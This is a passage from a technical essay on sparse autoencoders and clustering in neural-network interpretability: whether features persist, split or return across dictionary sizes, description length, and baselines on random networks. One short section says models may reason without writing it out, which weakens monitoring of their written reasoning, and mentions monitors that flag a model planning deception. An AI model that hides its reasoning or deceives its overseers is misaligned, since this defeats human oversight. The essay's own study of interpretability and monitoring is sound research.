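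A latent counted as persistent if every larger SAE contained a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the atoms. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents were persistent. As the theory predicts, common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, except in the smallest SAEs.

The table compares persistence in the Gemini SAEs with the agreement between two SAEs that differ only in their random seed.

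| Latents | Match in a second run of the same size | Match in every larger SAE | Match in every larger SAE, if the smaller one has k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

For the SAE with 32,768 latents, only a few more features lack a match in larger SAEs than in an SAE of the same size trained with a different seed. For the smallest SAE, with 512 latents, the difference is much greater, so many of its features depend on its size.

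To test the effect of the data, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of text. Pairs of these SAEs shared 26 to 59 per cent of their latents. PCA directions from the same mixtures mostly had no matches, and at most 15 per cent matched. Some of the mixtures overlapped, which could raise agreement for both methods. PCA is also easy to beat on this test, because small changes in the data can rotate directions with similar variance.

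To test the third prediction, the researchers used three hierarchies with known labels: the first one or two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the best latent on half the data and calculated its F1 score on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, so broad categories did not disappear as the dictionary grew.

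Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. The table shows how many words the best Gemini latent for "starts with a" detected, grouped by their first two letters.

| Latents | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" now covered most of those words. At 131,072, the SAE had both these narrow latents and a broad one for "a".

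The largest Gemini SAE also contained sequences such as music, jazz and John Coltrane, or food, potatoes and hash browns. The researchers found 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow latents by comparing when latents were active. But a broad latent qualified even if it was inactive on about a quarter of the inputs that activated the narrow one, so these pairs may include a good deal of absorption.

On the same vectors, all the k-means clusters became smaller as their number grew, whereas larger SAEs kept a similar number of common latents and added rare ones. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because k-means puts each text in only one cluster, so the average cluster must shrink from 1/512 of the texts to 1/131,072. The contrast shows that a dictionary can keep broad features while adding narrow ones, but not that these features are the true ones.

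### Atoms and molecules

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain splitting by treating each latent of a small SAE as a "molecule" that combines several true atoms. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and each text contains "pet" and one of the two animals, with every feature present at strength 1.

| Latents available | Best atoms | Is any latent active on all pets? |
|---|---|---|
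| 1 | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 | Yes |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | No |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | Yes |

A single latent leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each text. Two latents remove the error completely, but neither is a general latent for pets. With three latents, the SAE can represent each feature separately.

In this simple version, however, the third latent doesn't improve the reconstruction, and it raises the number of active latents from one to two. Separating the features helps only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently and the SAE can use at least two active latents per text. Whether the broad feature returns therefore depends on both the data and the sparsity setting.

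The same account could explain some polysemantic latents. One latent in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents was active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The researchers described its atom as a weighted sum of 17 atoms from the SAE with 131,072 latents. The five atoms with the largest positive weights each had a narrower meaning.

Leask and colleagues did almost the opposite when they used a meta-SAE to divide the "Einstein" latent of a large SAE into broader parts that resembled the latents of a small SAE. Atoms from a large dictionary can therefore describe those of a small one, and the reverse is partly true. Neither decomposition alone shows which dictionary is closer to the features the model uses.

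### How strong is the evidence?

The main difficulty is sparsity, because the theory requires the SAE's k to match the true number of active features, K, which nobody knows for a real model. In the main tests, k increased with dictionary size, so their effects are hard to separate. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs k = 128 as well, persistence fell in most cases but remained substantial, and the broad features no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. This supports their advice about sparsity, but it means the most surprising result is not evidence about size alone.

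Their simulations suggest that k need not be exactly right. However, when k was much too low, latents often kept their directions across SAE sizes while their activation patterns changed. Comparing directions alone can therefore miss the kind of gaps in activation that absorption produces.

The cut-off of 0.7 is also low for a claim about atomic features. At that level, the earlier "blue square" atom would count as a match for "blue". The researchers repeated the comparison between text mixtures, counting only pairs in which neither latent had another possible partner. The shared fraction hardly changed, from 26–59 per cent to 25–57 per cent. Latents with several rough matches therefore probably don't account for much of the agreement, but both latents in a matched pair could still represent the same mixture of features.

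Another problem is that the latents of the largest SAE stand in for the true atoms, but an SAE with a million latents might divide them again. The researchers point out that the atoms for words beginning with "a" became almost perpendicular, with their median cosine similarity falling from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. They suggest that the similar latents for San Francisco landmarks in Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs are molecules that share an atom, and that a higher L0 would separate them. But k also doubled between the two Gemini SAEs, and perpendicular atoms aren't necessarily the correct ones. Two runs that both recover the true atoms should agree, so a second run of the largest SAE would have been informative, but the researchers compared seeds only at the three smaller sizes in the table.

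If features reflect the world rather than one particular model, different models should also share them. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, about 11,000 pairs of latents, or 8 per cent of each dictionary, had activations with a correlation of at least 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, there were about 27,000 pairs, or 21 per cent. The pairs included recognisable concepts such as trade tariffs and mechanical bearings, but most latents had no counterpart even at the lower cut-off.

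The tests also can't establish the linear postulate. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg show that the activations of twelve month latents are enough to reproduce the circular arrangement of dates, and argue that curved shapes are compatible with atomic features. But an SAE that split a single circular feature into separate latents would produce the same pattern. The agreement between SAEs has a similar weakness, because they were all TopK SAEs and could have made the same mistake. Training TopK SAEs on artificial vectors with the same overall variance and correlations as the real activations, but no sparse features, would show how much agreement the method produces by itself.

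### A theory in which splitting never ends

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose and examines what must be true of any dictionary that small changes cannot improve.

For two features, one condition is that the negative of the cosine similarity between their atoms lies within the range of values the second feature takes while the first is off. These values are measured from the second feature's mean and scaled so that its lowest value is −1. If the features are independent and sparse, the range is wide and the condition is easy to meet. But a "labrador" feature is always off when "dog" is off, so the range is the single value −1, and the cosine similarity would have to be exactly 1, making the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary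 of any size therefore can't contain both a broad feature and a narrow one that never occurs without it. Splitting and absorption both avoid this problem by making the latents mutually exclusive.

Dorrell also shows that splitting continues as the dictionary grows. As with the blue square, a single atom pointing directly at an activation has a smaller L1 penalty than two atoms that add up to it, so with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can use only one on each activation. This requires a separate latent for every direction in which activations lie, measured from the SAE's offset. Activations so close to the offset that encoding them isn't worth the penalty don't need one. In the extreme case, each activation has its own latent.

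The theories conflict because they are about different objectives. An L1 penalty always rewards replacing two active latents with one, but with a fixed k there is no reward for using fewer than k. The atomic theory's overlap condition also excludes dictionaries with very similar atoms. This rules out endless splitting in advance, because a dictionary that keeps splitting eventually contains many such atoms, but ordinary TopK training does not enforce the condition. The return of broad features in the Gemini SAEs suggests that splitting isn't inevitable with a fixed k, at least up to 131,072 latents.

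Dorrell tested the condition on an L1-trained SAE for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated the condition on text like the SAE's training data. Some pairs did on French and German text and on code, so the test could detect violations. The result doesn't directly contradict the hierarchies in the Gemini SAE, because those allowed the narrow latent to be active without the broad one. Dorrell's theory also describes ideal codes, which a one-pass encoder may not find.

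### The disagreement over canonical units

Leask and colleagues hold that small SAEs are incomplete, which is consistent with the atomic theory. The theory also predicts that larger SAEs will contain novel latents. On both views, sparsity can make SAEs combine separate features.

Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs produce different combinations instead of converging on one set of units as the dictionary grows. According to the atomic theory, however, these combinations are temporary. With enough latents and the right sparsity, they break up into stable features, and at M latents and K active features only one exact dictionary remains.

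The existing experiments don't settle this, because they differ in almost every relevant setting. Leask and colleagues trained all their GPT-2 SAEs with the same L1 penalty, and the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew from 768 to 98,304 latents. If GPT-2's activations each contain many more features than the number of active latents, the atomic theory would predict combined latents in the larger SAEs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used a fixed k for each SAE, with a larger k for larger SAEs, and studied one vector per text. GPT-2's residual stream has one vector per token, and nobody knows whether its features vary as much in strength and combination as the theorems require.

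A decisive experiment would train SAEs on the same residual stream while varying size and sparsity separately. It would include TopK and L1 designs, sizes well above 98,304 latents, and several seeds for each setting. Researchers could then apply stitching, meta-SAEs and the persistence test to the same dictionaries, with a cut-off well above 0.7. First letters would provide a hierarchy with known labels.

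If the atomic theory is right, then over some range of k, larger TopK SAEs should have broad latents without gaps, fewer combined latents, and common features that reappear with every seed. If the number of combined latents keeps growing with SAE size at every k, the theory fails for that model, either because the features aren't linear and sparse or because they don't vary enough. If broad features return in the TopK SAEs but continue to split in the L1 SAEs, there may be a unique set of features that only some methods find.

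Even the best result for the atomic theory might not give researchers a complete list of features. If a model has billions of features, as Anthropic's estimate from San Francisco suggests is possible, every SAE they can train will be too small. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary size that suits the task would then still be useful, but because resources are limited rather than because there is no correct set of features.

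## On what grounds can one method be preferred to another?

Researchers can reasonably prefer one method to another on several grounds, but these support different claims. If a set of features works well for a task, that justifies using it for the task, though the network may compute with other features. If the features describe the activations concisely, they are an efficient summary, but they may also have little to do with the network's computation. Evidence that a feature belongs to the network has to come from what the network does with its activations, and even then researchers must make an assumption about what counts as part of the network.

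### Judging a clustering by its use

*Clustering strategy and method selection*, by the statistician Christian Hennig, argues that no clustering method is best for every purpose. Hennig attributes the same view to von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon in *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012). He distinguishes constructive aims, where users divide data for practical reasons, from realist aims, where they hope to discover groups that exist independently of the clustering. A company can judge its market segments by their usefulness, even if no gaps separate its customers, while a biologist who delimits species wants groups that exist in nature.

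Hennig lists 13 properties that users might want from clusters, some of which conflict. For example, clusters of similar size have to include outliers, which makes some distances within clusters large. Connected dense regions can also contain points that are very far apart. Users therefore have to decide which properties matter for their purpose.

Usefulness seems a poor ground for realist claims, though, because whether a network represents deception doesn't depend on what a researcher wants to do with the answer. Hennig replies that realists also have to make choices, because data can contain several real groupings. Sociologists, for example, can define social classes by ownership, occupation, education or patterns of contact. Some real categories may also not show up in the data, as when men and women answer a survey in the same way. Researchers therefore have to specify which structure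 they are looking for and how it would appear in the data. For a neural network, that includes deciding whether a feature is a direction, a region or a curve.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, judge SAEs by purpose. They argue that SAEs are less effective for acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones.

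The negative results that Peng and colleagues cite all involve known concepts. Kantamneni and others trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents for Gemma 2 9B did no better than those that used the activations directly. In AxBench, an evaluation covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than an SAE at making a model mention a given concept. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do poorly at detection because they lose information when they reconstruct activations.

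The positive results come from tasks where the goal is to find the concepts themselves. For example, researchers can train an SAE on news headlines and look for latents that predict how much attention a headline gets. One such SAE had latents for protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions.

The 2026 version of the paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, drops "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title and says only that SAEs "may be" less effective for acting on known concepts. The AxBench result on steering is in dispute, since a later paper reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

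*Methodological disaster zone*, a 2026 commentary by Christopher Potts, questions the case for using SAEs to discover concepts. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and nobody has shown that it reliably finds the most general or most prevalent concepts in a model. Researchers also guide the search informally by adjusting the settings until the results look right or by choosing specialised training text. Potts estimates that the computation to train the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost $210,000 to $350,000, and argues that thousands or even millions of small supervised models could be cheaper than one large SAE.

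The importance of a complete or unique list of features depends on the type of discovery. Researchers studying headlines can test each candidate feature on new headlines, so they don't need the list to be either. Researchers doing a safety audit may also want to conclude that a dangerous concept is absent, and an incomplete list can't support that.

### What laboratories now choose

Two leading laboratories have recently given more weight to immediate usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had mainly tried to explain fully how networks work by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now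 favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives practical reasons. Researchers need to investigate why models misbehave, and reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore works on monitoring models' internal activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

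Clustering still has a role in this work. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, a tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. The tool clusters the layer's activations, fits a separate linear map to each cluster, and combines the maps with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The researchers judged the lens by how reliably it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, so the aim of the clustering is constructive, in Hennig's terms, and it doesn't matter whether the clusters are natural groups.

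The shift doesn't show that the more ambitious goal is unreachable. Potts points out that the DeepMind team had pursued it for only about four years, when one might expect it to take 40 or even 400. A useful monitor also depends on some realist claims. If it raises an alarm because a model seems to be planning a deception, its users need to know whether the model is really planning one.

### The shortest description

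A method can also be preferred because it describes activations more concisely. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a communication scheme in which a sender transmits a code for each activation and a receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild it. Among SAEs with equal reconstruction error, they prefer the one that needs the fewest bits.

If L0 latents out of m are active and each strength takes B bits, the code takes at most about

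L0 × (B + log₂ m)

bits, because the sender must identify each active latent as well as give its strength. A typical SAE for GPT-2 has about 65 active latents out of 25,000. With 7 bits per strength, it needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits, and another 7 bits would bring the total to 2,006. The paper gives 13,993, apparently because the two numbers were multiplied instead of added. The SAE has the shortest code even after this correction, but it explains only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two lose nothing.

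Description length penalises very wide, very sparse dictionaries, which sparsity alone would favour. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal error on images of handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, while sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

Minimising description length can also limit feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs, always at strength 1. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average. If the features are independent, it needs 0.95 bits per input, against 0.94 for two latents. If A and B occur together on 5 per cent of inputs, the two-latent version still needs 0.94 bits but the three-latent version needs only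 0.86, so the extra latent shortens the description.

### The choice of code

The table shows how much the choice of code matters in the toy layer, where the three kinds of text are equally common. It gives the average number of bits needed to send one text exactly. The sender encodes each coefficient separately in every row except the last.

| Description | Bits per text |
|---|---|
| "Music" and "French" | 1.84 |
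| "Music" and "French music", with negative coefficients | 2.50 |
| Two principal components | 2.50 |
| Three latents, one for each kind of text | 2.75 |
| One label naming the k-means cluster | 1.58 |

The first two dictionaries have the same error and sparsity, but the one with "music" and "French" gives a shorter description, which is a reason to prefer it. The k-means label identifies the same three groups as the three separate latents. It is even shorter, but only because the sender and receiver both know that each text belongs to exactly one group.

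Ayonrinde and colleagues justify encoding latents separately by arguing that people must be able to understand each feature without considering all the others. This is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but it concerns human understanding, so a dictionary chosen because of it need not match the network's features.

When one dictionary allows several codes for the same activation, as the four-atom dictionary did, the codes can lead to different explanations. In a public SAE for Gemma 2, two atoms point in almost the same direction, but the automatic description of one is about symbols and that of the other is about expressing inability. Using one instead of the other barely affects the reconstruction but completely changes the explanation. Researchers can often use description length to choose between such codes, because common strengths take fewer bits to encode than rare ones.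 A strength that occurs one time in four takes 2 bits, and one that occurs one time in 64 takes 6.

Two different sets of features can have the same description length. Suppose a layer represents blue and red squares and circles in equal numbers. Naming the colour and the shape separately takes one bit each, and naming one of the four combinations takes two bits. Description length therefore gives no reason to prefer separate features for colour and shape over one feature for each combination.

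### Features of the activations and features of the model

The post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that activations alone often can't settle which method to prefer. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which the network's computations use. It suggests looking for the features that make the network's computation simplest, with the fewest connections between features in different layers.

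In the coloured shapes example, suppose the next layer has four units that detect blue, red, squares and circles. With separate features for colour and shape, each unit needs one connection, for a total of four. With a feature for each combination, each unit needs two, for a total of eight, because the "blue" unit, for example, needs input from both "blue square" and "blue circle". If the next layer instead has one unit for each combination, the totals reverse. The simplest account of the computation therefore differs between the two cases, even though the activations are the same.

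Activations can also contain patterns that the network doesn't use. If all the inputs to a network lie on a complicated curve, its activations may lie on a curve too, even if no later computation depends on that curve. An SAE could then use hundreds of latents to represent it.

An unsupervised method can also report by-products of a network's computation as features. Suppose a network approximates x² by adding up ten neurons. Only their sum, which is one direction in the space of those neurons, affects the next layer. That direction can't be identified from the ten activations alone, so a method that uses only those activations may report several directions that look meaningful because they all vary with x.

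These are thought experiments, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Researchers can also test features after finding them, as Engels and colleagues did by moving activations around the weekday circle. Such tests are less helpful for choosing between similar units, because deleting "blue square" affects both a network that reads only colour and one that reads the combination of colour and shape.

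### Decomposing the weights

One response is to train on information from more than one layer, as transcoders do. The Apollo post describes this as a step in the right direction but questions whether current versions handle all the examples it gives. A more radical response is parameter decomposition, which divides the network's weights into parts that each perform a piece of the computation. The post argues that this should be possible in principle by choosing the division that minimises some measure of complexity.

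That measure brings in new assumptions. Suppose the layer after the toy layer copies both coordinates, so its weight matrix is the identity. We can divide the matrix into a part that copies "music" and a part that copies "French", or into parts that copy "music plus French" and "music minus French". Both divisions have two equally simple parts that add up to the same matrix, so the weights give no reason to prefer either.

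Counting the parts needed for each input breaks the tie in favour of the first division, as it did for a dictionary with rotated axes. But this criterion assumes that sparser is better, as an SAE does, and its result depends on the data. If French music becomes more than twice as common as each of the other two kinds of text, the second division needs fewer parts on average.

A reader replying to the post adds that weights don't reveal what a computation is about, so researchers still need inputs to interpret the parts. Even if they know exactly how a classifier separates A from B, they can't tell much about its safety without knowing what A and B are.

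In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the network's own neurons are already suitable units of analysis. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1, which helped persuade many of them that superposition was common. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier confusion mainly to flaws in the architecture and weak tools.

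If that holds generally, researchers can avoid training a second model with its own biases. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) explains that researchers at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, describe a neuron by the contexts in which it fires and the reason for each. Most neurons have only one such grouping, but someone must still choose the granularity by deciding when two contexts count as the same. Neurons also seem to miss most narrow concepts, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found.

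### Tests on random networks

If a method finds equally good features in a network that has learned nothing, high scores are weak evidence that it has found what a trained network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models and on three random versions:

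- the model as it was before training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same replacement, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start)

As a further control, they ran the trained model on random vectors that changed every time a token appeared.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the random-vector control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

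Training did make a difference that the standard scores did not show. Heap and colleagues measured whether each latent was active on one particular token or on many. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract features. In the random models, latents in later layers still mostly responded to only one or a few tokens.

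The SAEs may have described the random networks correctly, because text is already sparse (most words are absent from most sentences) and a random network can preserve much of that structure. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that preserving it is a simple form of computation. The scores measure whether latents have clear descriptions, and a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to describe clearly. The comparison also depends on the data. In earlier work on chess games by Karvonen and others, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

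### Tests with random latents

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomizes parts of the SAE instead. One baseline fixes the atoms at random directions, and another fixes the encoder's weights at random values. A third trains the atoms but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

On Gemma 2 2B, the third baseline came close to ordinary SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance without the restriction and 79 per cent with it. Language models' descriptions of BatchTopK latents were 90 per cent accurate for the ordinary SAE and 88 per cent for the restricted one. But a similarity of 0.8 still allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees, so an atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can end with a similarity of 0.6 to it. The baseline can therefore still learn a considerable amount.

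The fully fixed versions are a stricter test, and some measures did distinguish them from the ordinary SAE. They explained only 58 to 60 per cent of the variance. Another test measured whether one fact about a subject could be changed without affecting others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The fully fixed versions scored about 0.6 on this test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. But the best single latent detected concepts with 70 per cent accuracy whether the atoms were random or learned. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

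When all 3,200 features in the paper's artificial data were equally common and every SAE had the right size and sparsity, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK closely matched only three, yet explained about two thirds of the variance. TopK did better even though the number of active features varied between inputs, which BatchTopK allows and TopK does not. The researchers suggest that TopK's stricter limit left less room for alternative solutions. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent.

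The researchers present these results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general. They recommend crediting a new design with finding real features only after it clearly outperforms the random baselines.

Methods that look for features by intervening on a network need similar controls. Potts warns that a powerful enough method can find directions in a large random network that match almost any target. These matches usually fail on new examples, so tests of generalisation can expose them. But Potts also cites a proof by Sutter and others that very powerful nonlinear methods can find arbitrary structure in a network, and doubts that such tests alone can solve that problem.

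### What agreement between methods proves

Researchers can also report results under several methods and settings, and place more trust in features that keep appearing. This agreement is weaker evidence if the methods could make the same mistake.

If a method reports 80 per cent of the real features and 20 per cent of the spurious candidates, it is four times as likely to report a given real feature as a given spurious one. If a second method has the same success rates and makes independent errors, the two are 16 times as likely to agree on a real feature as on a spurious one. But if the second method repeats 90 per cent of whatever the first one found, real or not, the ratio stays at four, and their agreement adds no evidence that a feature is real.

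Two TopK SAEs with different seeds are closer to the second case, because they share their assumptions about sparsity and direction. Hennig notes that researchers use "stability" for several different things, including similar results with new samples, added noise, or other algorithms. A report of stability is therefore informative only if it specifies what changed.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the toy layer, k-means has a unit for French music and the two-atom dictionary doesn't, but both distinguish all three kinds of text. A researcher can report that the layer contains this information while leaving open whether French music is a separate feature. A report based only on k-means wouldn't show how much that feature depends on the method.

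Independent methods can find the same pattern even when the network does not use it, as with the curve in the Apollo example. They can also find the same single-word features in a random network. Agreement between methods therefore supports a claim about the activations, but a claim about the network needs further evidence. The weekday circle has both kinds of support, because two clustering methods found it among SAE latents and interventions showed that models use it.
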